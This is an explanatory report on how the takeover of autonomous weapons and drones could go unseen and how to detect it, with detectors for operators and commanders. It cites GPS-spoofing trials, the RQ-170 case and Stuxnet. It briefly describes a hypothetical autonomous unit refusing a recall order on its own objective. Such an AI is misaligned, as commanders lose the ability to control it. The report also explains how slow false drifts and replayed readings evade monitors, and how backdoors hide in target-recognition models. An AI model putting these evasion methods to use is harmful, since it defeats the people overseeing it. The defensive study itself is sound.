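# Detecting the takeover of a fielded autonomous weapon, and what doubt does to operators and commanders

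## What a takeover is and why it can go unseen

A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target or runs short of power. Suppose one is three hours into a patrol. Every few seconds it sends its ground station a short message reporting that the motor and battery are good, there are no faults, and its position is as planned. The operator reads the messages and sees nothing wrong. She would see the same messages if an adversary had gained control of the munition an hour ago and was waiting for a better moment to use it.

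In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Vignard asked how operators would know that an autonomous weapon "was working correctly and had not been compromised" if it operated where communications fail. She drew on a 2015 meeting of experts and on interviews, and offered scenarios rather than tests. Unlike the weapon in her question, the munition on patrol has a working link, but the link helps less than one would expect.

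The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), this is the most commonly cited definition, though no definition is universally accepted and most writers treat autonomy as a matter of degree. The wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. It is also not settled whether fully autonomous weapons have already been used in combat, though Small Wars Journal discussed in August 2026 what would follow if they had.

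Two people are responsible for such a weapon in the field. The *operator* supervises it during a mission, and the *commander* decides whether to use, restrict, recall or disable it. The weapon's *permission state* is the set of actions that its software may carry out without new human input. A commander who has doubts can reduce these permissions without disabling the weapon. For example, a munition might keep permission to fly and film but lose permission to strike.

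A *takeover* occurs when an adversary gains control over some or all of what a system does, through its commands, sensor inputs, software or learned model. Partial control may be enough for an adversary who wants a munition to overlook one kind of vehicle and does not need to control the munition's flight.

### Four routes, and what each leaves undisturbed

The most familiar way to take over a drone is through its command link. Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*, describe adversaries who place themselves between a small drone and its ground station and alter the commands, or the telemetry (the drone's reports on itself), passing between them. A drone that receives an altered command carries out a correctly formed order from the wrong person. Its software is unchanged and its sensors are still accurate,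 so an engineer who inspected it would find nothing wrong. The operator may notice a course that nobody on her side ordered, unless the adversary also alters the telemetry. The survey covers small civil aircraft, whose links often have weak protection, so it shows how the attack works but not how often it would succeed against a military link.

An adversary can also leave the commands and software intact and feed a sensor or receiver false signals that it accepts as real. This is called *spoofing*, and researchers did it with satellite navigation signals in trials between 2011 and 2013. The drone computes its position report from the same receiver that took in the false signals, so the report can match the planned route exactly while the aircraft is somewhere else. Sharifi and colleagues note that most small drones navigate only by GPS. Some also carry inertial sensors, which measure the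 aircraft's own motion and need no outside signal. On these drones, spoofing may make the two sources disagree, which is evidence of the attack.

Cameras can be attacked in the same way. Vignard gives the example of a stop sign altered so slightly that a person sees nothing odd, but a vehicle's neural network classifies it as a speed limit sign. The adversary has changed the sign and left the network exactly as its owner trained it.

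Changing the onboard software gives an adversary much more control. An adversary who rewrites a drone's firmware, the low-level code that runs its hardware, can take complete control of the aircraft, according to Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues (2025) in *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies*. The radio link and sensors still work correctly, but the altered program generates every message the operator receives. Someone can plant this program during production, distribution or an update, and Shrestha and colleagues warn that compromised components may be hard to detect once the aircraft is on a mission.

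The learned model, which recognises targets, is a neural network whose behaviour comes from training examples rather than written rules. An adversary who tampers with the training can leave a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour built into software or a trained model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Of the four routes, this one disturbs the weapon least. The commands, sensors and program code are all in order, and the model performs well on every test that doesn't contain the trigger. If the owner approved the model with the backdoor already in it, even a check that the weapon carries the approved model will pass.

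### Why an adversary would wait

An attacker might leave a captured system running normally to keep collecting intelligence from it. Shrestha and colleagues recount that in 2011 a computer virus infected the systems of US Predator and Reaper drones at Creech Air Force Base, recorded pilots' keystrokes during missions, and survived repeated efforts to remove it. In their account, the virus did not steer the aircraft. If it had crashed one, it would have recorded much less. Security Affairs' *AI, Cyberwarfare, and Autonomous Weapons*, a security trade press article, lists studying operational decision patterns, along with hijacking the weapons, among the things attackers could do inside a compromised military AI system.

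Timing can also keep a takeover hidden. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the system's makers do not know about, and Vignard points out that the exploit loses its value once anyone announces, discovers or uses it. An attacker can in effect use it only once, and so has good reason to save it for the day of a battle rather than use it on a routine patrol. Until then, it can sit in the weapon without giving any warning.

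An adversary also has reason to stay hidden when a weapon is one of many. Units of the same class usually share software and therefore, as Vignard notes, its flaws. If an adversary has gained access to three munitions out of two hundred and makes one misbehave, the owner may ground the class and look for the cause, so the adversary does better to gain access to the rest first.

These arguments apply to some of the four routes more than others. Altered software and backdoored models can lie dormant for months with no further effort from the adversary. A spoofer has to keep transmitting to keep control, and someone who has broken into a radio link may lose it at the next change of keys, so adversaries using those routes have more reason to act at once. Waiting is also risky because a routine update may remove the flaw. Some adversaries may mainly want the weapon to be grounded, and a single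 conspicuous misfire would help them achieve that.

### Why the machine's own reports do not settle the matter

Health messages exist to catch faults, and for faults they work. A failing battery does not arrange its own voltage reading, so a good reading is a reason to think that the battery is good. An adversary in control of the software can arrange the reading. The difference is easy to state in terms of odds:

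odds of takeover after the message = odds before it × (chance of the message if taken over ÷ chance of the message if sound)

A munition that hasn't been taken over nearly always sends "no faults". If the adversary makes a captured one send it just as often, the message is equally likely from either and tells the operator nothing about whether hers has been captured. If she thought there was a 1% chance of that before reading the message, she should still think so after reading it and a thousand more like it.

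The Department of Defense requires the interfaces of autonomous weapons to give operators "transparent feedback on system status". This rule is sensible for a sound weapon, but if an adversary has taken over the weapon, the feedback is only as trustworthy as the component that produces it. A status report is evidence against a takeover only if it depends on something the adversary does not control.

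### Jamming, malfunction and plain error

Jamming uses noise to cut off a weapon's communications link or satellite positioning, but it does not give the jammer control of the weapon. A malfunction is a failure of a part or a program with no adversary involved. In an error, the system works as built but gets the answer wrong. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes a recognition system that flags a person as armed when the video shows no weapon, a mistake that its users might have had no way to predict.

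On an operator's screen these can look alike. When a small drone loses its command link it may hover, fly home or land, depending on how its owner configured the autopilot, and a drone that suddenly turns for home might be jammed, broken or under new orders. (An adversary who knows which of the three reactions to expect has a little control after all, so the line between jamming and takeover is thinner than the definitions suggest.)

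A refused recall is even more ambiguous. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes a hypothetical defensive unit that ignores a recall order because its software treats the order as contrary to its objective. No adversary is involved. The commander would see only that the unit had not come back, which would also happen if the link were jammed, the receiver had failed or an adversary had taken over the unit.

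Wreckage also does not always show whether a takeover occurred. In 2012 an S-100 drone crashed into its control vehicle during a test flight in South Korea, killing one person and injuring two. Shrestha and colleagues cite reports that the South Korean military investigated whether North Korean GPS interference could have caused the crash.

The Department of Defense's directive uses one word, "failure", for human error, malfunctions, coding errors, jamming, spoofing, cyber-attack and infiltration of the supply chain. The definition includes any "actual or perceived" loss of function, so it also covers an operator's mistaken belief that the weapon has gone wrong. The broad term makes sense for a designer, who must prevent unintended engagements whatever their cause. But a commander needs to distinguish the causes, because the remedies differ. A jammed munition may be fit for use as soon as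 the jamming stops. A broken one needs repair, but the others can usually keep flying. If a munition was taken over through shared software, the others that run it could be compromised too.

### What autonomy takes away

The pilot of a remotely piloted aircraft can constantly compare what it does with what she tells it to do. If she moves the stick left and the aircraft does not bank left, she knows within a second or so that something is wrong. The operator of an autonomous munition may have given it only an area and a list of targets, hours earlier. Almost any flight path inside the area is consistent with those instructions, so the operator has little to compare its behaviour with. Vignard expected flaws shared across a class of weapons to go unnoticed for longer as operators moved further from their weapons in space and time.

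An unseen takeover is a greater risk when a weapon loiters for a long time without a communications link, because an adversary has more time to find a flaw and the owner has no way to check the weapon. Vignard quotes an estimate from the US military research agency DARPA that software flaws last ten months on average before anyone finds and patches them. She also asked whether owners who learned of a flaw in a deployed weapon could patch it remotely, recall it or at least trigger a safe shutdown.

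A weapon's behaviour can also vary for legitimate reasons. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that experts called "non-human", and it was a strong move. Vignard concluded from this that operators who get used to surprising behaviour from a weapon lose one sign that it has gone wrong. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* (2026), an analysis from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), warns that generative and agentic AI can bring uncontrolled non-determinism into weapons, meaning that a weapon may act differently each time it meets the same situation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that an update, retraining or learning in the field can change a weapon's behaviour after its legal review. The owner may then lack an up-to-date description of normal behaviour, even if no adversary has interfered.

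A munition that accepts no commands after launch has no command link to steal, and Vignard records the argument that jamming is itself a reason to build more autonomous weapons. But such a munition cannot receive a recall order, and an attacker can still use the other three routes to take it over.

### Where evidence can come from

One source of evidence is the weapon's *behaviour*, which includes what it does and whether its sensors agree with one another and with the laws of motion. The usual measure is the *prediction error* (also called the innovation or residual), the difference between a sensor's reading and the reading that the system's own model predicts. A large error suggests a false signal or a fault. The owner has to set a limit on the error, and a stricter limit raises the *false alarm rate*, the share of sound systems wrongly flagged. Even at a low rate, false alarms can far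 outnumber true ones. If an adversary controls one munition in a thousand, a detector that always catches it and wrongly flags one per cent of the others will flag about eleven munitions, ten of which are sound.

In *remote attestation*, a device (the prover) sends signed evidence of its *software state* to another party (the verifier), which checks it. A compromised machine could falsify a report about itself, as it could a health message, so attestation relies on a *root of trust* to sign the evidence. This is the small part of the device, usually hardware, that measures the software and signs the result, and it has to be trusted without further proof. The verdict also depends on *evidence freshness*, which is how recently the device produced the evidence. A munition that passed its check before launch may be running different software three hours later. Even the correct software does not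 protect a munition against false satellite signals.

Checks on a weapon's model state and checks on its conduct each miss things that the other can catch, so *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes using both. A registry would record whether the model state is fixed, versioned or attested, and a separate measure would compare the weapon's conduct with an expected pattern. An unauthorised learning update would be grounds for revoking the weapon's authority to operate.

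The third source is *human observation*. An operator may have information that no onboard detector has, such as a radio call from troops who can see the munition, or the knowledge that nobody would have sent it to that valley. How she interprets this information depends on how much she already relies on the weapon. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 studies, describes two errors. People either accept a system's decisions even when they are unjustified, or constantly monitor and override it. The aim is *calibrated trust*, which means relying on a system as much as its reliability warrants. Takeover makes this unusually hard because the weapon's reliability can fall from high to nothing between one message and the next, while the long record of good service on which the operator bases her trust remains accurate.

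## Drones steered by false satellite signals, 2011 to 2013

On 4 December 2011 Iran announced that it had brought down an RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed American stealth drone on a CIA surveillance mission. State television then showed the aircraft, apparently intact. Iran claimed to have captured it by spoofing its GPS receiver, or feeding it false signals, which led a group at the University of Texas to test whether anyone could do that to a drone in flight. The group took over a small helicopter drone in 2012 and a yacht in 2013. Whether Iran spoofed the RQ-170 is still unresolved, but the trials help explain why a navigation system can miss false signals.

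### What happened to the RQ-170

The fullest version of Iran's claim appeared in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, whose unnamed source was working on the captured aircraft. He said that Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications, which put it on autopilot, and then fed it false GPS positions so that it landed in Iran, at what it computed to be its home base in Afghanistan. He attributed the damage to its underside, which Iran had hidden behind banners on television, to a difference of a few metres in altitude between the landing site and the base. Iranian officials gave conflicting accounts, according to Reuters' *Pilot error may have caused Iran drone crash* (2011), variously claiming to have shot the drone down and to have tricked it into landing.

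American officials denied that Iran had played any part, but their explanations also varied. A Pentagon spokesman quoted in ABC News' *U.S. Continues Radio Silence on Drone Held by Iran* (2011) said the controllers had lost control and there was "no indication of hostile activity". Two officials told Reuters investigators were considering a combination of pilot error and mechanical failure. Reuters also reported that the drone had broken into several large pieces, which Iran put back together.

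Early in 2012 a former intelligence official gave Fox News a different account, according to Iran Times' *US probe says American pilot may have landed drone in Iran*. The official said that one of the drone's three main data streams had begun sending its operator bad information, and that the operator might have landed it in Iran without knowing where it was. The CIA's review had failed to reproduce the fault. The Air Force chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, said that the Air Force understood the cause, but he would not state it, according to Iran Times' *US Air Force says it knows what brought drone down*. The Air Force kept flying its other RQ-170s. The only dissent was unverified and came from an unnamed official, cited by the Washington Free Beacon, who pointed to American reports of GPS spoofing.

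The RQ-170's failure to return to base is consistent with either a malfunction or spoofing. International Business Times reported that the drone's makers had programmed it to return if it lost its data link, and one argument was that it had probably malfunctioned because it did not. *Hacking Drones* (Wesson and Humphreys, 2013) describes such a malfunction in August 2010, when a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its link because of a software problem, failed to turn back as programmed and wandered into restricted airspace over Washington. But a spoofed RQ-170 would also have failed to return, because its autopilot would have been flying to the wrong place. The bad data stream is also inconclusive, since either a faulty sensor or a false signal could have caused it. Government Executive's *Officials* (2011) noted that officials saw no evidence of hacking, but added that "it's not clear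 how they would know that."

Encryption is a better reason to doubt Iran's claim. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, call the claim "highly questionable" because the drone should have been using encrypted military GPS signals, which are extremely hard to forge. But they say that if the designers had let the drone fall back on civilian GPS when the military signals were jammed, an adversary could have jammed those signals and forged civilian ones. Whether the RQ-170 had such a fallback is not public.

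Nobody now disputes that the drone's operators lost contact with it on 29 November or that Iran has it. There is no public proof that Iran jammed the link or spoofed the receiver, and accounts differ on whether the drone landed or crashed.

### The helicopter at White Sands

The Texas group asked a narrower question, whether false civilian signals could take over a drone that relied on civilian GPS. The Department of Homeland Security let the group try this at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 19 June 2012, provided it brought its own drone. The group chose a Hornet Mini, an $80,000 helicopter of a type police forces use, according to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), a release from the group's research centre. The aircraft was about five feet long, weighed about ten pounds and had no special modifications. It carried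 an altimeter, a magnetometer, inertial sensors and a GPS receiver, and its software combined their readings into one estimate of position.

According to Shepard and colleagues, the ground controller ordered the helicopter to hover at about 60 feet, where it held its position automatically. The transmitter, on a hilltop about 620 metres away, sent false signals, and the receiver switched to them from the real ones without a break. The false signals then indicated that the helicopter was climbing, so the autopilot descended to correct for it. The helicopter dropped towards the desert until a safety pilot took manual control just before it would have hit the ground.

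The Hornet Mini descended even though its altimeter was working and unaffected by the attack. Its software took direct measurements of height from the altimeter and ignored the height that GPS reported, but it also used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height. The false speed pulled the estimate away from the true height, and the software gave the altimeter too little weight to stop the descent.

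An Aviation Week article quoted by the UT Radionavigation Laboratory describes the falling helicopter's operator as "unaware control has been hijacked". The trial could not establish this, because the researchers owned the aircraft, knew that the attack was coming and had a pilot standing by. They therefore did not measure how long an unsuspecting operator would take to notice. The conditions also favoured the attacker. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012), which reports the test from the manufacturer's side, describes the takeover of "an unprotected UAV in ideal conditions".

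Steering a captured drone is much harder than capturing it. Once false signals replace the real ones, the autopilot no longer holds the drone to its true position. The attacker has to do this instead, which requires knowing the drone's real position to within metres at every moment and estimating where its autopilot is trying to go. Shepard and colleagues concluded that it was not difficult to make a drone crash, "but fine-grained control certainly is".

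Ten years later this was still true of commercial drones. In *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues (2022) tested popular DJI and Autel models in a controlled chamber. The drones were vulnerable, but taking complete control required carefully adjusting the false signals in real time. Outdoors, an attacker would also have to track the drone. The owner of an armed drone is therefore more likely to lose it to a spoofer than to see the spoofer fly it accurately to a target of his own.

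### How a false position passes the prediction-error test

The Texas group studied both problems in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014). Whether the navigation system detects a capture depends largely on the prediction error.

Software like the Hornet Mini's uses a Kalman filter, which repeats the same steps many times a minute. The filter uses its latest estimate of position and speed, along with the inertial sensors, to predict where the drone will be at the next GPS reading. When the reading arrives, the filter subtracts the predicted position from it to get the prediction error, then moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading. A filter with a built-in test checks the error before moving its estimate, and flags the reading if the error is too large.

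Here is an illustration of how a designer might set the limit, with invented figures. Suppose that with genuine signals the prediction error in one direction follows a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of 5 m. The designer accepts a false alarm rate of 1%, meaning here the share of genuine readings that the test wrongly flags. In a normal distribution, 1% of values lie more than 2.58 standard deviations from the mean, so the limit is

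2.58 × 5 m ≈ 12.9 m

If a false signal suddenly shifts the reported position by 40 m, the error is eight standard deviations, and the test will almost certainly detect it.

Now suppose that the false position moves by only 2 m at each reading, and that the filter adopts every reading that passes. Each prediction starts from the last false position, so the next error is also about 2 m, plus the usual noise. After twenty readings, the drone is 40 m from where its software places it. Each false reading has about a 1.6% chance of setting off the alarm, compared with 1% for a genuine one. The chance of no alarm in twenty readings is about 72% during an attack and 82% otherwise, so an operator who has seen no alarm has learned very little about whether the drone is under attack.

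A 1% rate would also be too high in practice. If the receiver gave one reading a second, the operator would get about 36 false alarms an hour and would soon start ignoring them. The designer could cut this to about one every twelve days by allowing one false alarm per million readings. But the limit would then rise to about 24.5 m, so the check would miss larger false shifts than before.

Averaging many readings makes a steady push in one direction easier to detect, because random errors tend to cancel out. With the same 1% false alarm rate, a test on the average of twenty readings would catch the 2 m push about 22% of the time, and a test on the average of a hundred would catch it about 92% of the time. After a hundred readings, however, the drone would be 200 m off course. A steady error can also have an innocent cause, such as wind that the model does not include.

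A capture can therefore go unnoticed if the false position starts close to the true one and then drifts from the predicted position no faster than noise, wind or current could explain over the period the detector examines. Readings from the drone's other sensors must also match the false position or be too imprecise to show that it is wrong.

### The yacht that kept a straight line on the chart

Ships meet this condition easily, because they drift with currents that nobody on board can measure directly. In June 2013 the Texas group tested the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht, in the Mediterranean. According to UT Austin, the group wanted to know how difficult spoofing was at sea and how easily the sensors on the bridge would reveal it. Humphreys said in Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course* that the attack would have worked from miles away, but the trial did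 not test this because the researchers put their equipment on the yacht's upper deck.

The false signals led the yacht through a series of slight turns onto a parallel course hundreds of metres from the intended one, and no alarm sounded. Humphreys told Inside GNSS that everyone could feel the ship turn, but the chart display showed a straight line. According to The Maritime Executive's *How to Steal a Ship*, however, the captain and crew knew about the test but could not detect the changes in course, because the changes were so subtle and the ship was out of sight of land. The two accounts may describe different turns. Even if the crew felt a turn, they would have learned little from it, because a ship also turns when it corrects for a real current.

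A ship's crew can check GPS against dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its compass heading and its speed through the water. But crews normally use the difference between the two positions to estimate the effect of wind and current, so if the false GPS position moves slowly enough, they will read the error as current. In *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, Bhatti and Humphreys found that even the best combination of compass, speed log and a model of the ship's motion would not reliably reveal a subtle attack before the ship was dangerously far from its supposed position.

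Radar could help much more, because echoes from the coast should match the chart. However, they often match poorly even when nothing is wrong, because tides move the shoreline and charts lack detail. Many crews therefore do not rely on the comparison. Far from land, there may be no coast to compare with the chart. Nearby ships broadcast their positions, but those positions also come from satellite receivers, and an attacker can falsify the broadcasts.

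Bhatti and Humphreys designed their detector to minimise the chance that a ship passes a safety limit without an alarm, and chose how often to compare GPS with dead reckoning for that purpose. This goal suits spoofing better than the usual goal of fault detectors, which is to raise the alarm as quickly as possible, because a false offset may do no harm if it is small but can run the ship aground if it is large and undetected.

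Crews can miss a large error even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In June 1995 the antenna cable of the cruise liner Royal Majesty came loose soon after the ship left Bermuda for Boston. The GPS unit switched to dead reckoning, and nobody on the bridge noticed. The ship was 31 km off its track by the time it approached Nantucket. The crew misidentified one buoy, ignored the absence of another, and kept trusting the display even after a lookout saw blue and white water ahead. The ship ran aground minutes later.

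Afterwards, manufacturers made the loss of satellite signals more obvious on bridge displays, and a second GPS unit became standard. Bhatti and Humphreys point out that neither change would help against spoofing. The crew would see no loss of signal, and both units would receive the same false signal.

### What each defence leaves open

Military GPS signals are very hard to forge because they are unpredictable to anyone without the keys. For this reason, Humphreys told Congress that military drones were not at risk, according to Fox News' *Congress hears warnings about drones in US skies*. Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist, had told The Christian Science Monitor that even modern combat-grade GPS was "very susceptible" to manipulation. Humphreys has the better argument on forgery, but encryption does not stop jamming. A drone that loses the military signals has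 to navigate by something else, and if it falls back on civilian GPS, it loses that protection against forgery. Civilian signals could carry a digital signature too, but in 2012 the proposals for this were still years from use and would have left five minutes between checks on each satellite's signal.

A receiver with two antennas can compare the directions that signals come from. Real signals arrive from satellites spread across the sky, while forged ones from a single transmitter all arrive from the same direction. The second part of The Maritime Executive's *How to Steal a Ship* (2017) advises shipowners to mount two antennas as far apart as possible, so that an attacker has to deceive both consistently. It also recommends receivers that use Europe's, China's and Russia's satellites as well as GPS. Both measures make an attack harder, though someone with enough equipment might still succeed.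 A small drone has little room to separate its antennas, and Shepard and colleagues warn that most such defences add hardware and cost.

A spoofer cannot reach a drone's inertial sensors by radio, so comparing their position estimate with GPS over a long period could reveal a slow false drift that no single reading would show. But errors in the inertial estimate grow quickly. If an accelerometer has a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the position computed from it will be wrong by 18 m after one minute and by 1.8 km after ten, because the position error is half the acceleration error multiplied by the square of the time. Better sensors drift more slowly but cost more. The software must also keep an inertial track that GPS has not corrected. If it keeps adjusting the inertial estimate to match the false GPS position, the two will agree and the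 comparison will not detect the spoofing.

A drone that detects false GPS signals still needs another way to navigate. Shepard and colleagues recommended requiring civilian drones over 18 pounds to withstand or detect four standard spoofing attacks in a laboratory, and argued that detection should come with a way to navigate without GPS. Wesson and Humphreys point out that returning to base after a lost link also depends on sound navigation. Likewise, if its owner has not noticed the spoofing, a munition could correctly carry out a genuine recall order and still land in the wrong country.

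Software can work out a drone's position without satellites by matching the camera's view of the ground with stored images. Some autonomous submersibles already use maps of the seabed in a similar way. But a camera cannot see through cloud, and open water or featureless desert gives the software little to match. Wesson and Humphreys explain that GPS became the main navigation sensor on drones because it is accurate in all weathers, so a drone that relies on its camera loses some of that advantage. An operator can also compare the camera view with the map by eye, which researchers later tested in experiments with hijacked vehicles. Both checks depend on live pictures, and an adversary who had compromised the software could replace them with recordings, as the attackers at Natanz did with centrifuge readings.

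## Natanz and the monitors built to catch false normal readings

The best documented case of a machine reporting normal operation after an adversary took it over comes from an industrial plant rather than a weapon. At the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, the Stuxnet malware interfered with the centrifuges in the years before 2010. Engineers outside Iran obtained and analyzed Stuxnet's code, whereas the public evidence on the RQ-170 consists of pictures and conflicting statements. A centrifuge hall is also easier to check than a munition in flight because staff can walk up to the machines.

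### What the screens would have shown

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas in a fast rotor to separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Natanz ran its centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades. Its IR-1 centrifuges were an old design that broke often, so Iran built a protection system to keep production going. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from its neighbours. If the gas pressure then rose, another valve let some gas out. Langner (2013) argues in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that Iran could not have kept enriching uranium without this system.

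The earliest known version of Stuxnet attacked the protection system. *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec, dates it to November 2007 at the latest. The malware sat in an industrial controller, between the sensors and the plant's own control program, and at first passed every signal on unchanged. It could wait about 30 days for the process to reach a steady state. Then it recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and played them back in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure build up. The plant's control program kept running, but on the recorded readings, and its commands to the valves had no effect. Langner points out that the loop would have reached the alarm software as well as the control room screens, so an automatic alarm was no more able than a person to detect the change.

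According to McDonald and colleagues, the malware could wait up to two hours for the pressure to change. In that time, the same 21 seconds of recorded readings would have played more than 300 times. Real readings contain noise and rarely repeat exactly, so a program that checked for repetition might have found the loop. But an adversary could get past that check with a longer recording.

In 2009 the attackers switched to a simpler method, changing the rotors' speed. The IR-1 normally turns at 63,000 revolutions per minute. Stuxnet raised this to 84,600 for fifteen minutes, and about a month later it slowed the rotors almost to a standstill and sped them up again over fifty minutes. During these runs it suspended the control program, which then stopped updating the speeds held in the controller's memory. Any display that took its figures from that memory would have shown the speeds from just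 before the attack. Because rotor speed is constant in normal running, the frozen figures would have looked right. Many accounts instead describe staff watching recorded readings, which Langner calls the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* supports Langner, reporting that the recording routine was still in the later versions but was incomplete and never ran.

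All of this comes from the code, and these analyses include no confirmation from operators at Natanz. Langner could not establish how many controllers Stuxnet infected, or whether staff used the Siemens display software that the later version targeted. McDonald and colleagues say it is unclear whether the early version succeeded. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, gives some evidence of damage. It describes a major problem that affected at least 11 cascades between November 2009 and late January 2010. That fits the speed attack, though Langner warns that the troubles inspectors reported in 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

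Ordinary breakage would have helped to hide the damage. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency put the normal failure rate at up to ten per cent a year, according to ISIS. At the top rate, about four thousand running centrifuges would produce a little over one failure a day, and a few more would have looked routine. Langner thinks the attackers wanted the damage to pass for ordinary breakage. The early version of Stuxnet could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but it monitored their condition closely, apparently so that it could stop before causing a disaster that Iranian engineers would have traced. He concludes that the aim was to wear the rotors out early and to make the control systems seem "beyond their understanding" to the people who ran them.

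An antivirus company in Belarus found Stuxnet in 2010, after the attackers had added conspicuous code to help it spread between Windows computers. The plant's instruments had not exposed it. Langner believes that staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard the rotors slow down and speed up if they had taken off their ear protection. The sound would have reached them without passing through the controller.

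### A secret signal in the commands

The prediction-error test, which failed against slow false drifts in the satellite trials, also fails against a good recording. A recording of normal running contains normal noise, so once the filter that makes the predictions has adjusted its estimate to follow the recording, the errors look just as they would in a sound plant. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) calls the standard detector "completely useless" here if the filter and controller together are stable, meaning that any initial mismatch between the recording and the prediction dies away. If they are unstable, the mismatch grows and the detector can catch a long replay, but designers normally want a stable system.

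In 2009 the control engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a remedy now known as *physical watermarking*. The controller adds a small secret random signal to its commands and checks that the sensors reflect it. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, a later review that Sinopoli co-wrote, give the command at step k as

u_k = u*_k + Δu_k

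Here u*_k is the command that would run the machine best, and Δu_k is the watermark, a random signal that averages zero over time. The watermark pushes the machine slightly away from its best operation, and the controller's model predicts how the sensor readings should change as a result. If an adversary replays yesterday's readings, they contain the effects of yesterday's watermarks instead of today's, so the controller's prediction errors grow. Cryptographers use the same principle when one party sends a random number and checks that the reply contains it, to confirm that the reply is fresh.

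An example with invented figures shows how much this helps and what it costs. Suppose that a machine's reading at each step equals the command plus random noise with a variance of 1, and that the best command is always zero. The controller adds a watermark with a standard deviation of 0.5, and therefore a variance of 0.25. In a sound machine the controller knows the watermark and allows for it, so the prediction error is only the noise. During a replay, the error also contains the old watermark, which is in the recording, and the new one, which is missing from it. The variance of the error is then

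1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5

A test that adds up the squares of a hundred errors, with its limit set for a false alarm rate of 1%, would detect this replay about 74% of the time. Without the watermark, it would raise the alarm in only 1% of replays, the same rate as when there is no attack. But the watermark also raises the variance of the machine's output from 1 to 1.25. If the designer doubles the watermark's standard deviation to 1, twenty errors are enough to detect the replay about 90% of the time, but the variance of the output rises to 2.

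Engineers usually express this loss as a rise in a single figure that combines the machine's deviations from its target with the effort spent on control. Weerakkody and colleagues simulated a set of four water tanks fed by two pumps and compared watermarks that raised this figure by between 10 and 100 per cent. To demonstrate a replay attack, they accepted a 30 per cent rise and a 5 per cent false alarm rate. Those are serious drawbacks for a machine that is sound nearly all the time. On a loitering munition, the watermark would cause constant small movements that drain the battery and disturb the camera.

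Watermarking also assumes that the adversary cannot read the commands, but at Natanz, Stuxnet was inside the controller that issued them. If that controller had generated a watermark, the malware could have read it, and the program meant to check for it would not have been running during the speed attack. The plant would have needed a separate device to add the watermark and check the sensors, with connections that did not pass through the infected controller.

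A ground station could run the same check on a drone by commanding small random course changes and looking for them in the telemetry. This would expose an adversary who was feeding old telemetry into the link, but not altered flight software, which receives each command and can calculate what an uncompromised drone would report.

Later researchers have also used deliberate disturbances to detect false sensor signals. In *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, Tian, Li and Zhong (2026) assume that the defender can trust a few sensors. Their detector calculates which readings are possible if the other sensors are sound, and which are possible if particular ones are compromised. The two sets may overlap, leaving some readings ambiguous, so the detector makes small, limited changes to the control commands to separate the sets. Once they no longer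 overlap, the method guarantees detection if noise stays within known bounds. The evidence so far is a simulation of drone navigation under false satellite and laser-ranging signals, and the guarantee fails if the adversary also controls the trusted sensors.

### Comparing a vehicle with its own physics

A monitor can also check a vehicle without disturbing it, by comparing its motion with a model of how it should respond. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, call the equations in such a model *control invariants*. Shrestha and colleagues explain that these combine the vehicle's physical characteristics, its control algorithm and the laws of physics. When a four-rotor drone receives a command to roll by ten degrees, for example, its weight, motors and controller settings determine how fast it should roll. The monitor computes the expected angle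 from the equations and compares it with the observed one.

In *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles with Control Invariants* (Usama, 2018), the alarm goes off only when the differences add up past a threshold within a set period, called the monitoring window. One large difference is not enough, because a gust of wind can cause that.

Choi and colleagues applied the method to eleven vehicles, including four-rotor and six-rotor drones and ground rovers. It detected false sensor readings, false signals to the motors and changes to the controller's settings, and it added very little to the computing load. The changed settings are the most interesting case for a weapon's owner, because the vehicle responds more sharply or more slowly than the engineers modelled, even though nothing is broken and no signal is false. The experiments show that one check can cover several kinds of interference,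 but the researchers chose the attacks themselves, so it remains unknown how often the check would stop an adversary who knew the threshold.

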